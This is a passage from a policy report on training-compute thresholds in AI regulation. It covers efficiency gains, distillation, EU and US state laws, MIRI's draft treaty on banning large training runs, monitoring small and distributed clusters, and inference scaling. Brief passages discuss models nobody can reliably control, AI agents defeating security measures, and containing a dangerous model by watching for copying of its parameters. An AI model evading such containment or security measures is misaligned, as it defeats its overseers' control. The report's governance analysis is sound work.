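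Barnett counts only published experiments, so researchers used more compute than these figures show, and confirming that an innovation works at larger scale may take much more. But researchers might have managed with less, since they would probably use compute more carefully if they had less of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting limit on compute might lead researchers to develop methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A cap could then become less effective by steering research towards methods that get around it.

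### Distillation

Developers can also lower the compute a capability needs through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Ordinary pre-training shows a model only which word came next. A teacher can supply the probability it gave to every possible next word, so the student learns more from each example. The Epoch AI article that explains this cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. This 33-fold reduction equals more than three years of progress at g = 3. DistilBERT was small by current standards, and the same ratio may not hold for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

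A developer without access to the teacher's probabilities can instead train on text that the larger model has written, called synthetic data. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and generating synthetic data took up about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget. Developers can also use one model to filter or improve another's training data.

Distillation weakens training-compute thresholds because regulators usually count only the compute used in the student model's own training run. Training the teacher model used more compute, perhaps years earlier and in another country. A regulator could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but that would be difficult when the student has learned from several models or from machine-written text on the internet. The regulator would also need to know that the student's run had taken place.

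Distillation lowers the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has, but by itself it doesn't produce a model more capable than the teacher. Supervising the largest developers therefore affects distillation too. If a company finds a dangerous ability while testing a new model and keeps the model private, outsiders can't distill it. If it publishes the parameters, they can run or modify the model directly and may not need to train a student. If it sells access, customers can collect the model's answers and train on them unless the company notices and stops them.

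### Cheaper capabilities and more capable leaders

Efficiency improvements help both large and small developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance over time. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe introduced both ideas in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), where the scarce input was data.

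Pilz and colleagues measure training in dollars rather than FLOP, so their model includes cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. The price of a fixed amount of computation on machine-learning chips had been halving about every two years. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips let more people afford 16 H100s but don't change how much computation those 16 can do.

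The model has three kinds of developer: a company that spends heavily to build the best AI systems, a firm with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first none of them can build a system with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large company becomes able to build one, then the firm, and eventually the individual. By the time the individual has X, the large company has a more capable system. In practice its lead grows faster than it does in the model, because large companies have also been increasing their spending and keeping their best methods secret.

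The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. In the worked example, the capability takes 4.8 years to fit on 16 H100s at g = 3. If the fivefold growth continued for that long, the largest runs would grow from 10^26 to more than 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about the size that Belfield thought possible by 2030. The small cluster could then train a model with the original capability, but it would be much further behind the largest runs than at the start.

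*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds a similar split in actual models. The compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell up to 8,000-fold over the period it covers. But advances in the best models came mainly from a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, while the algorithmic improvements that developers shared raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. The large fall in compute for modest capability also reflects differences between developers, since the least efficient needed up to 61 times as much compute as the most efficient to reach the same capability.

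A lead of this kind helps with early warning but does little for prevention, because the individual eventually gets X however far ahead the leaders are. The leaders' advantage can also shrink if a task has a performance ceiling, because later improvements then mainly help small developers catch up. For example, computers could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is now worth very little. Some dangerous tasks may also have a ceiling. If a model can already give complete and correct instructions for making a particular weapon, a more capable model adds little to that danger.

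### Whether defences can be ready in time

Supporters of narrow monitoring can accept all of this and still argue that thresholds needn't fall. They can say that early warning gives governments time to prepare, so by the time anyone can train such a model on a small cluster, its capability is no longer dangerous enough to justify monitoring small clusters. Pilz and colleagues argue more cautiously that oversight of large developers helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time", and they want governments to use that time to build defences.

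The time available is shorter than the worked example suggests, because the first person to misuse a capability may have much more than 16 H100s. A state or company with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in about two years at g = 3, one year at g = 10 and under seven months at g = 60. Distillation could shorten this further, and theft or publication of the model's parameters would end the delay at once. The leading developer also has to notice the capability, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available.

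Computer security is probably the most favourable case. A company with a stronger model can search for flaws in software before people with weaker models find them, and once users have installed the fixes, attackers can no longer exploit those flaws. Even if the leading companies' models stop improving, these companies can run many more copies than an attacker can. The weak point is installation, since a fix doesn't protect a hospital or water company that hasn't applied it.

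Biology is much less favourable to defenders. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Governments could instead control the physical steps of making such an agent, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting some laboratory equipment. That might remove the need to monitor small computing clusters, but it would mean monitoring the people who buy synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment.

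Some defences would intrude on people who have nothing to do with AI development. Pilz and colleagues say that protecting people from manipulation by AI systems may require monitoring private communications. A government that did this might monitor compute in only a few data centres, but it would watch ordinary people more closely than if it had asked owners of 16 H100s to register them.

Defence is least effective against models that nobody can reliably control. If a model's own behaviour is the danger, the leading developers can't safely use equally capable models to defend against it, and delay alone doesn't make such models less dangerous. A careful company might decide not to build one, but each year more people would be able to. Pilz and colleagues think that an extended pause could require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and that even these measures might fail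 to control the spread of such models.

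## Which way compute thresholds in AI law have moved since 2023

If better algorithms keep making dangerous abilities achievable with smaller training runs, lawmakers who want to cover those abilities should be lowering their thresholds. So far, neither the EU nor any US authority has lowered a binding training threshold or raised one already in force, though President Trump removed one when he revoked the 2023 executive order.

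| Rule | Training threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | How the figure can change | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Reports to the federal government | Commerce Department could update it | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | 10^25 | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Delegated act of the European Commission | In force, unchanged |
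| EU guidelines, "general-purpose" model | 10^23 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Commission revises the guidelines | In use, not binding |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | New act of the legislature | In force, unchanged |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety framework, incident reports | New act of the legislature | Takes effect January 2027 |

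These laws mostly require companies to disclose, test and manage risks. None bans training runs above a certain size, so the record only shows what governments with aims more modest than prevention have done. We can't tell from it whether a government trying to achieve prevention would have to keep lowering its threshold.

### What each threshold covers

The 2023 order set its main threshold above every model known at the time and directed the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions as needed. The department came close to doing so once, in September 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. The proposal kept the order's figures for training runs and clusters but raised the minimum connection speed for a covered cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have narrowed the reporting requirement slightly. Trump revoked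 the order before the bureau finished the rule.

The EU's presumption of systemic risk starts ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. The count is cumulative and, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as well as pre-training. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's benchmark results, its number of registered users and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the Union use it.

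The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

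The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model is much lower. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23 FLOP as an indicative criterion for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. An earlier draft had suggested 10^22, so the threshold rose tenfold during consultation. The duties attached to it are lighter and mostly involve documenting how the provider built the model and what data it used.

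The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists delays to the rules on high-risk systems, bans on AI systems that generate certain sexual material, and simpler paperwork for smaller firms, but no change to the compute threshold. Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (October 2026) still gave the EU threshold as 10^25 and the California and New York thresholds as 10^26.

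California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a training cost of more than $100 million. Its successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), kept the compute threshold and replaced the cost test with a revenue test for the heavier duties. Any developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only developers whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a full safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

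SB 53 was narrowed to cover fewer and richer companies as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists amendments that raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluded all models below the compute threshold. The committee attributes the changes to "opposition concerns".

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in June 2025 covered some models distilled from larger ones. That would have addressed one weakness of counting only the compute used to train the model itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since enacted its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and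 incident reporting.

The state laws have no federal counterpart. Apart from chip export rules, which measure hardware, the federal government has relied on voluntary commitments since it revoked the order. Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The accord is voluntary, so it creates no binding threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the state laws are inspiring a possible federal bill. Such a bill may bring back the 10^26 threshold at the national level.

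### How the updating clauses work

The EU can change its threshold without passing a new law. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts a delegated act, a measure that fills in or amends details of existing legislation. It then notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. The new threshold takes effect unless either body objects within three months, a period they can extend by three more.

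Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to "reflect the state of the art", citing algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while cheaper computation is a reason to raise it. "State of the art" seems to favour raising the threshold as the best models use more compute, but the Commission could also defend lowering it.

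California's clause is slower. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions and recommend changes. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, public comments, and whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them. It must also prefer simple definitions that outsiders can check. The department stopped taking comments in June 2026. Its recommendations go to the legislature, which doesn't have to adopt them.

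Earlier California proposals would have allowed faster changes. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency set the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) notes that a draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but the final version removed that power. As a result, it is much harder for officials to lower the threshold quietly in California than in Brussels, and also harder to raise it quickly.

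The wording of California's review favours raising thresholds over lowering them. The department must keep the definition of a frontier model aimed at models "at the frontier", and that of a large developer aimed at "well-resourced" ones. Elsewhere in SB 53, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, but says that additional legislation may be needed then. It therefore seems to have regarded lowering the thresholds as a separate decision rather than a routine update.

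Suppose a government set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, and apply the rates from earlier in this report. If efficiency tripled each year, the government would have to cut the threshold 27-fold by October 2026, to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, for it to keep marking the same capability. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, it would have to raise the threshold 125-fold, to about 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP, to keep pace with them. The two results differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and a clause that only requires officials to keep the number up to date leaves open which goal they should follow.

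The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a static threshold of 10^26 operations will miss new models that are just as powerful but took less compute to train, while still flagging older, less efficient ones. It assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, or grows about 1.7-fold a year, which is near the slow end of published estimates. If efficiency improves faster than that, the mismatch between the threshold and models' capabilities will grow sooner.

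### Proposals to raise, lower or add to the thresholds

Nearly all the government pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the figure and letting companies rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 it still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

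In the United States, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) also argues for a definition that follows the frontier and warns that a broad definition would unnecessarily regulate relatively benign models.

Calls for lower thresholds come mainly from people who want to stop dangerous training altogether. MIRI, for example, has proposed a ban at 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global mechanism for pausing large training runs. An expert panel would run a broad set of capability tests on new models, and could adjust the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier one. Because the trigger is always a fall in the compute required, the threshold would tend to go down. The proposal also calls for a substantial safety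 margin because the tests are imprecise, and this margin would presumably lower the threshold further.

A third group would add other tests to the compute figure. SB 53's revenue test spares a start-up the heavier duties even if it trains a very large model. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists a $10 billion valuation, $1 billion in capital raised for AI, $500 million in annual AI research spending, $500 million in AI revenue and 500 AI staff alongside an adjustable 10^26 FLOP threshold. It also has a separate capability requirement. Tests of company size can keep monitoring on large companies even when computation gets cheap, but they are a poor guide to danger because a small firm with an efficient method would fall below all of them. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports that critics also worry companies will stay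 just below 10^26 FLOP or arrange their business to avoid the revenue test.

Experts disagree about whether compute should be the measure at all. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper published by an Oxford research group, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 specialists in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. The idea of a single training compute threshold averaged −0.53. Respondents were most divided over whether some thresholds should be defined by training compute. Those outside the private sector tended to support using compute to pick out models for closer study (0.79), while those in the private sector leaned slightly against it (−0.17). Respondents widely agreed that compute alone shouldn't decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

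Respondents also wanted thresholds to be future-proof, with an average of 1.47, but none of the survey's statements about how thresholds should change over time concerned compute. The survey therefore doesn't show whether respondents favored raising or lowering compute thresholds. It also predates SB 53 and most of the growth in reasoning models, and Schuett and colleagues warn that its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

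### How many developers the thresholds cover now

The revoked order now covers nobody. For the EU's 10^25 threshold, the available counts are second-hand and cover models rather than developers. Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) reported 12 models in April, a figure it attributed to Epoch AI. A month later, its *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* (2026) put the number above 30. The two counts probably include different things, since so many new models are unlikely to have appeared in a month. Leading companies each have several models of this size, so 30 models might come from only 10 to 15 developers.

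That number will probably grow if the threshold stays the same. Harned cites a rough estimate that a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost $7–10 million in 2024, a sum many start-ups can raise. The EU unit that evaluates these models had 36 staff when enforcement began, so the Commission has a practical reason to prefer a higher threshold.

California's heavier duties almost certainly apply to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, which have the hardware and the revenue. Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba also have the revenue, but it is less clear whether they have crossed 10^26, because companies rarely publish their training compute. That would put the total between five and ten, the range Belfield wanted international oversight to focus on. New York's law should cover much the same companies when it takes effect. Which companies to cover is still unsettled in California, according to *Trust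 but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice.

The most likely expansion of California's rules would leave the 10^26 FLOP threshold unchanged. In September 2026, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and cases of AI agents defeating security measures. Experts convened under the order advised on recommendations that the state published in November. Under the recommendations, as described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the power to order a dangerous model shut down. The legislature may narrow these proposals, as it narrowed SB 53. But if the standards do cover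 all AI companies, some duties would reach developers far below the threshold.

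## What a ban on large training runs would have to monitor

California's law requires a handful of companies to disclose what they are doing. A ban on large training runs would also have to catch people who hide their work, so it would have to monitor anyone with enough chips to break it. The most detailed plan for such a ban is the draft treaty that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025 and has since revised. The United States and China would lead it, each with a veto over its technical body, and other countries would join. The treaty would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligent AI safely, which could take decades.

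Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt their draft. It is still a good test of whether compute monitoring can stay confined to large training clusters, because they tried to work out everything a lasting ban would need while leaving ordinary computer users alone.

### The thresholds

| What the rule covers | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
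| Any training run | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Post-training, including any further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Any training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Chips in one place or network | Above 16 H100-equivalents, or the memory of 16 H100s | Registration and a monitored site |

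The treaty sets a separate limit on post-training because it can't eliminate models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the parameters of many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments couldn't stop people from running those models but could prevent large changes to them.

The middle tier would restrict training runs as well as monitor them. A US inspector and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the training site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars. At the same rate, 10^22 FLOP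 would cost about $10,000, which many university research groups could afford.

The cluster threshold also affects universities. MIRI describes 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, as roughly the size of a well-funded university lab's cluster. Chips count together if they are in the same place, have very fast connections or work on the same job. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would stay within the limit, but adding a third in the same building would exceed it, apparently even if a different research group owned it. Large data centres could stay privately owned and in place, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger, monitored facility and use them remotely.

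### Why the limits are so far below the frontier

The 10^24 limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. MIRI doesn't consider even the leading models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense, but it set the limit below their training compute because nobody knows how much a dangerous model would take. Developers can use small experiments to predict how much a model's prediction error will fall with more compute. But those predictions assume that methods and data stay the same, and they don't show when a model could, for example, carry out AI research on its own. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the right decision is to brake.

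The team also expected a treaty to take effect only after one or two years. Training would become more efficient in the meantime, which could eliminate much of the apparent safety margin. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years later would produce a model as good as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. If it rose tenfold each year, which is Ho's best guess, the same run would match one of 10^26 FLOP today, the threshold in California's law.

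The main reason not to set the limits even lower is that they would start to affect hobbyists. MIRI wanted the 10^22 limit to be high enough that nobody would cross it by accident, and very few individuals own more than 16 H100s.

Someone who thinks that only much larger models are dangerous could allow much larger unregistered clusters. A cluster of 64 H100s running at half their 16-bit speed would need about 500 years to do 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of a leading training run in 2025. Even with methods ten times as efficient, it would need about 50 years. But it could do 10^24 FLOP in about a year, so 64 chips are far too many if a model trained with that much compute might be dangerous. People therefore disagree about cluster size mostly because they disagree about which models to prevent.

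### Finding clusters of sixteen chips

Large clusters are the most urgent and the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues estimate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the banned level and when authorities could expect to have registered them all.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target date for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 |
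| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Satellites and electricity records can reveal a site with 10,000 H100s. To find a few dozen chips in an office building, authorities would have to rely more on sales records, informants, undercover operations and payments to owners who come forward. Sales records have gaps because smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, by the draft's estimate.

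MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable". The draft treaty's main text gives countries 120 days to find and register every covered cluster, but an appendix expects clusters of 16 to 100 chips to take two years. MIRI says it deliberately gave ease of monitoring little weight when it chose the thresholds. Its main reassurance is that somebody might notice a two-year training run. If the technical body cut the threshold to eight H100s, as the draft allows, there would be more clusters to find and each would be harder to spot.

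The authors decided that the treaty should not require owners to register every chip. They ask only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, partly because they expect few unregistered chips to remain once authorities have registered the clusters. If many remained, the obvious remedy would be to register individual chips and their buyers.

### Training spread over many sites

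A limit on cluster size assumes that each small cluster works alone. If many clusters can train one model together, the relevant measure is their total computing power, and an inspector who looks at one of them may see nothing unusual. The draft treaty already forbids this, because it counts chips that work on the same job as one cluster wherever they are, but the connection between them is hard to detect.

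Ordinary internet connections used to be too slow for training a model across distant sites, which would have made a ban harder to evade. Researchers have since found ways to train with much less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning by Al Ramiah and colleagues that limits on network speed are becoming less useful, since large-scale training can now work with about a hundredth of the connection speed it once needed.

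According to Peter Barnett, both leading AI companies and smaller groups were publishing research on efficient distributed training by 2026. It remained unclear whether distributed training could keep up with the largest training runs, which use purpose-built data centres. Even if it could not, a government enforcing the MIRI treaty might still have to deal with distributed runs. The treaty's ban starts at a hundredth of California's threshold, so a distributed run could violate it while being far smaller than the leading companies' runs.

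The team's own proposals show how this problem pushes monitoring towards smaller sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned that governments might have to monitor "even relatively small data centers". Their example of a small-to-medium amount of computing power was 5,000 chips, about 300 times the limit in the treaty draft that followed a year later. They also recommended tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because many separate sites might act as one.

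MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) reported that the treaty's original definition of a covered cluster did not deal adequately with distributed training. The team therefore had to add a second test, five months after the treaty was published and before any government had adopted it. Under this test, a cluster also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. A site needs memory to hold the model it is training, and the team calculates that the new limit would make a hidden network more expensive and easier to detect. The calculation extrapolates from published experiments to larger runs that nobody had yet attempted.

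Barnett thinks a memory limit might be enough. He gives three other options in case it isn't. The first is a lower limit on cluster size, which he says would make tracking more difficult and more intrusive. The second is checking internet traffic, though a competent adversary might evade the checks. The third is direct searches by intelligence agencies.

Traffic monitoring could cover every customer of an internet provider, even if the provider looked only at the volume and timing of data, not its content. Intelligence work could in principle focus on a few suspects, but the public would have little way of checking that it did.

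Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting. These methods can trace people and money as well as computers. A large hidden network would need many sites, buyers and technicians, and any of the people involved might talk or leave a record. MIRI concludes that somebody would very probably discover such a network. That seems reasonable if a private group runs it, but less certain if the operator is a government that controls its own police and can punish informants.

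Mueller takes the most sceptical position. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes him as calling AI compute "just distributed computing". He thinks controlling it as a general capability would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. This goes too far for now, because ordinary computers are still poor substitutes for AI chips in large training runs. But the same paper warns that if distributed training continues to scale, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect the largest runs by their physical signs.

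### Monitoring research as well as chips

Controlling hardware would still fail eventually if better methods let people train a dangerous model on consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and add that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They propose restricting research instead.

They think hardware monitoring can stop at 16 chips only if governments also prevent people from discovering how to train more capable models on fewer chips. Unlike steady progress, a sudden advance might give governments no warning. By one estimate, the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than today's deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

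The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on distributed training methods, faster or more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture those chips. The technical body would divide this work into "controlled" research, which it would review, and "banned" research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. The authors suggest that the restrictions might later extend to research on consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently.

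Chip limits alone wouldn't stop this research, since many past innovations needed little hardware. The draft therefore has governments interview researchers, track where they work, and place US and Chinese auditors in some organisations. A later MIRI paper examines more than 20 ways to check compliance, including international search warrants and reviews of training code. According to MIRI, software could do some of these reviews and show the code to a person only if it found a problem.

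How many people this would affect depends on how broadly governments apply it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The relevant hardware companies have about a million employees, and millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Interviewing 5,000 researchers is feasible, but a ban on teaching and publishing would affect many more people, including students who have never trained a large model.

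Governments have imposed secrecy on dangerous research before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. AI research is much harder to contain than nuclear weapons research was in 1946, because many people outside government already know the methods and have the equipment.

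Interviews with researchers would achieve less if AI systems did the research. Barnett says that restrictions focused on people would then be far less effective. AI systems already do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so this part of the plan may become outdated sooner than the limits on chips.

### Costs, intrusion and desktop machines

The authors acknowledge substantial drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI abilities, companies and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might leak trade or military secrets. In the United States, the government might have to compensate owners for any chips it took. The restrictions on chip design could also slow improvements in hardware used for purposes other than AI, although the draft is meant to cover only AI chips.

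They also acknowledge that a government could abuse central control of AI hardware and records of what researchers do. They argue that an unrestricted race is more dangerous, because whoever controlled the first superintelligent AI could gain unrivalled power. They would limit abuse by defining the authorities' powers narrowly, dividing control between countries and requiring transparency. This argument can persuade only readers who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect. Others will see new surveillance powers with little benefit.

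The boundary with personal computing is less clear than the $500,000 figure implies, because Nvidia sells desktop AI hardware that is often within a factor of three of its data-centre chips on most measures of performance. But nearly 50 of these machines would have to be in one place to reach the cluster threshold, so an individual owner would not cross it by accident. Most people are also far from the memory limit. A top gaming card from 2025 has 32 gigabytes, and exceeding the limit would take more than 40 such cards.

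Sales monitoring is a more immediate concern, because it begins above one H100-equivalent. That threshold is tied to a 2022 chip while desktop hardware keeps improving, so authorities could end up tracking sales to individuals without any change to the rule. The treaty's limits on chip research would slow that process, so the draft again relies on restricting research to avoid monitoring personal machines. The draft also counts hardware made for other purposes that people can adapt for AI, and it leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to later negotiators.

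Supporters can reply that most AI chips are in large data centres. According to the draft's modelling, authorities would register most of the world's AI chips quickly, but would take longer to register the small clusters that make up most of those covered. Inspections would therefore burden mainly large companies, although much of the searching would be for clusters with small owners.

Barnett would like small buyers to rent AI chips rather than own them, even before there is a treaty. Renting would keep chips easy to locate and spare many people from registering hardware. But a researcher who gives up a private cluster for rented chips has to trust the company that runs them. That company knows who its customers are and how much computing they use, and a government can order it to share its records.

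## Monitoring the running of models as well as their training

MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep running existing models, on the view that none of them could cause a catastrophe. Barnett describes two ways that could change. Letting a model compute for longer can make it more capable without further training, perhaps to a dangerous level. And if somebody trains a dangerous model, governments will have to monitor the machines that can run it. Either change would extend monitoring from training to inference, which far more people do.

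### More capability without more training

Inference scaling means getting better results from a trained model by letting it compute for longer on each task. The model can reason at greater length, check and correct its work, or make several attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect on hacking tasks in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. AISI and the security firm Irregular gave models from 2025 much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the full budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

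AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gain from extra compute by how long the tasks take people. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours, and with 50 million tokens they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on software engineering tests by about 25%. But on HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra compute seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

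Models also do better on longer attacks when they can use more tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated company network and a simulated industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

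These budgets are tiny compared with training compute. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, processing 50 million tokens takes about 10^19 FLOP, or 1/600,000 of its training compute. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU's AI Act nor the revoked US order imposed any duty based on inference compute. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer.

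*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends that regulators include inference in any measure they use to judge performance. Adding inference compute to the training total would achieve little, because a 50-million-token attempt would increase the total by less than a thousandth of one per cent. Testing models with generous inference budgets would be more informative, but the AI Act's testing duties could still miss a smaller model that becomes dangerous only when it runs for longer.

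### Containing a dangerous model

A few chips can run a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train. Barnett therefore concludes that to contain a dangerous model, governments would have to bring even small clusters into monitored sites, which might be prohibitively difficult.

A dangerous model is easiest to monitor when its developer has kept it private. Barnett would then want governments at least to monitor the developer's inference and watch for signs that anyone was copying the parameters out. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the parameters inside one data centre with strong security and monitoring it closely. This works only if the authorities know about every copy. Once copies can run on personal machines, monitoring data centres can't contain the model.

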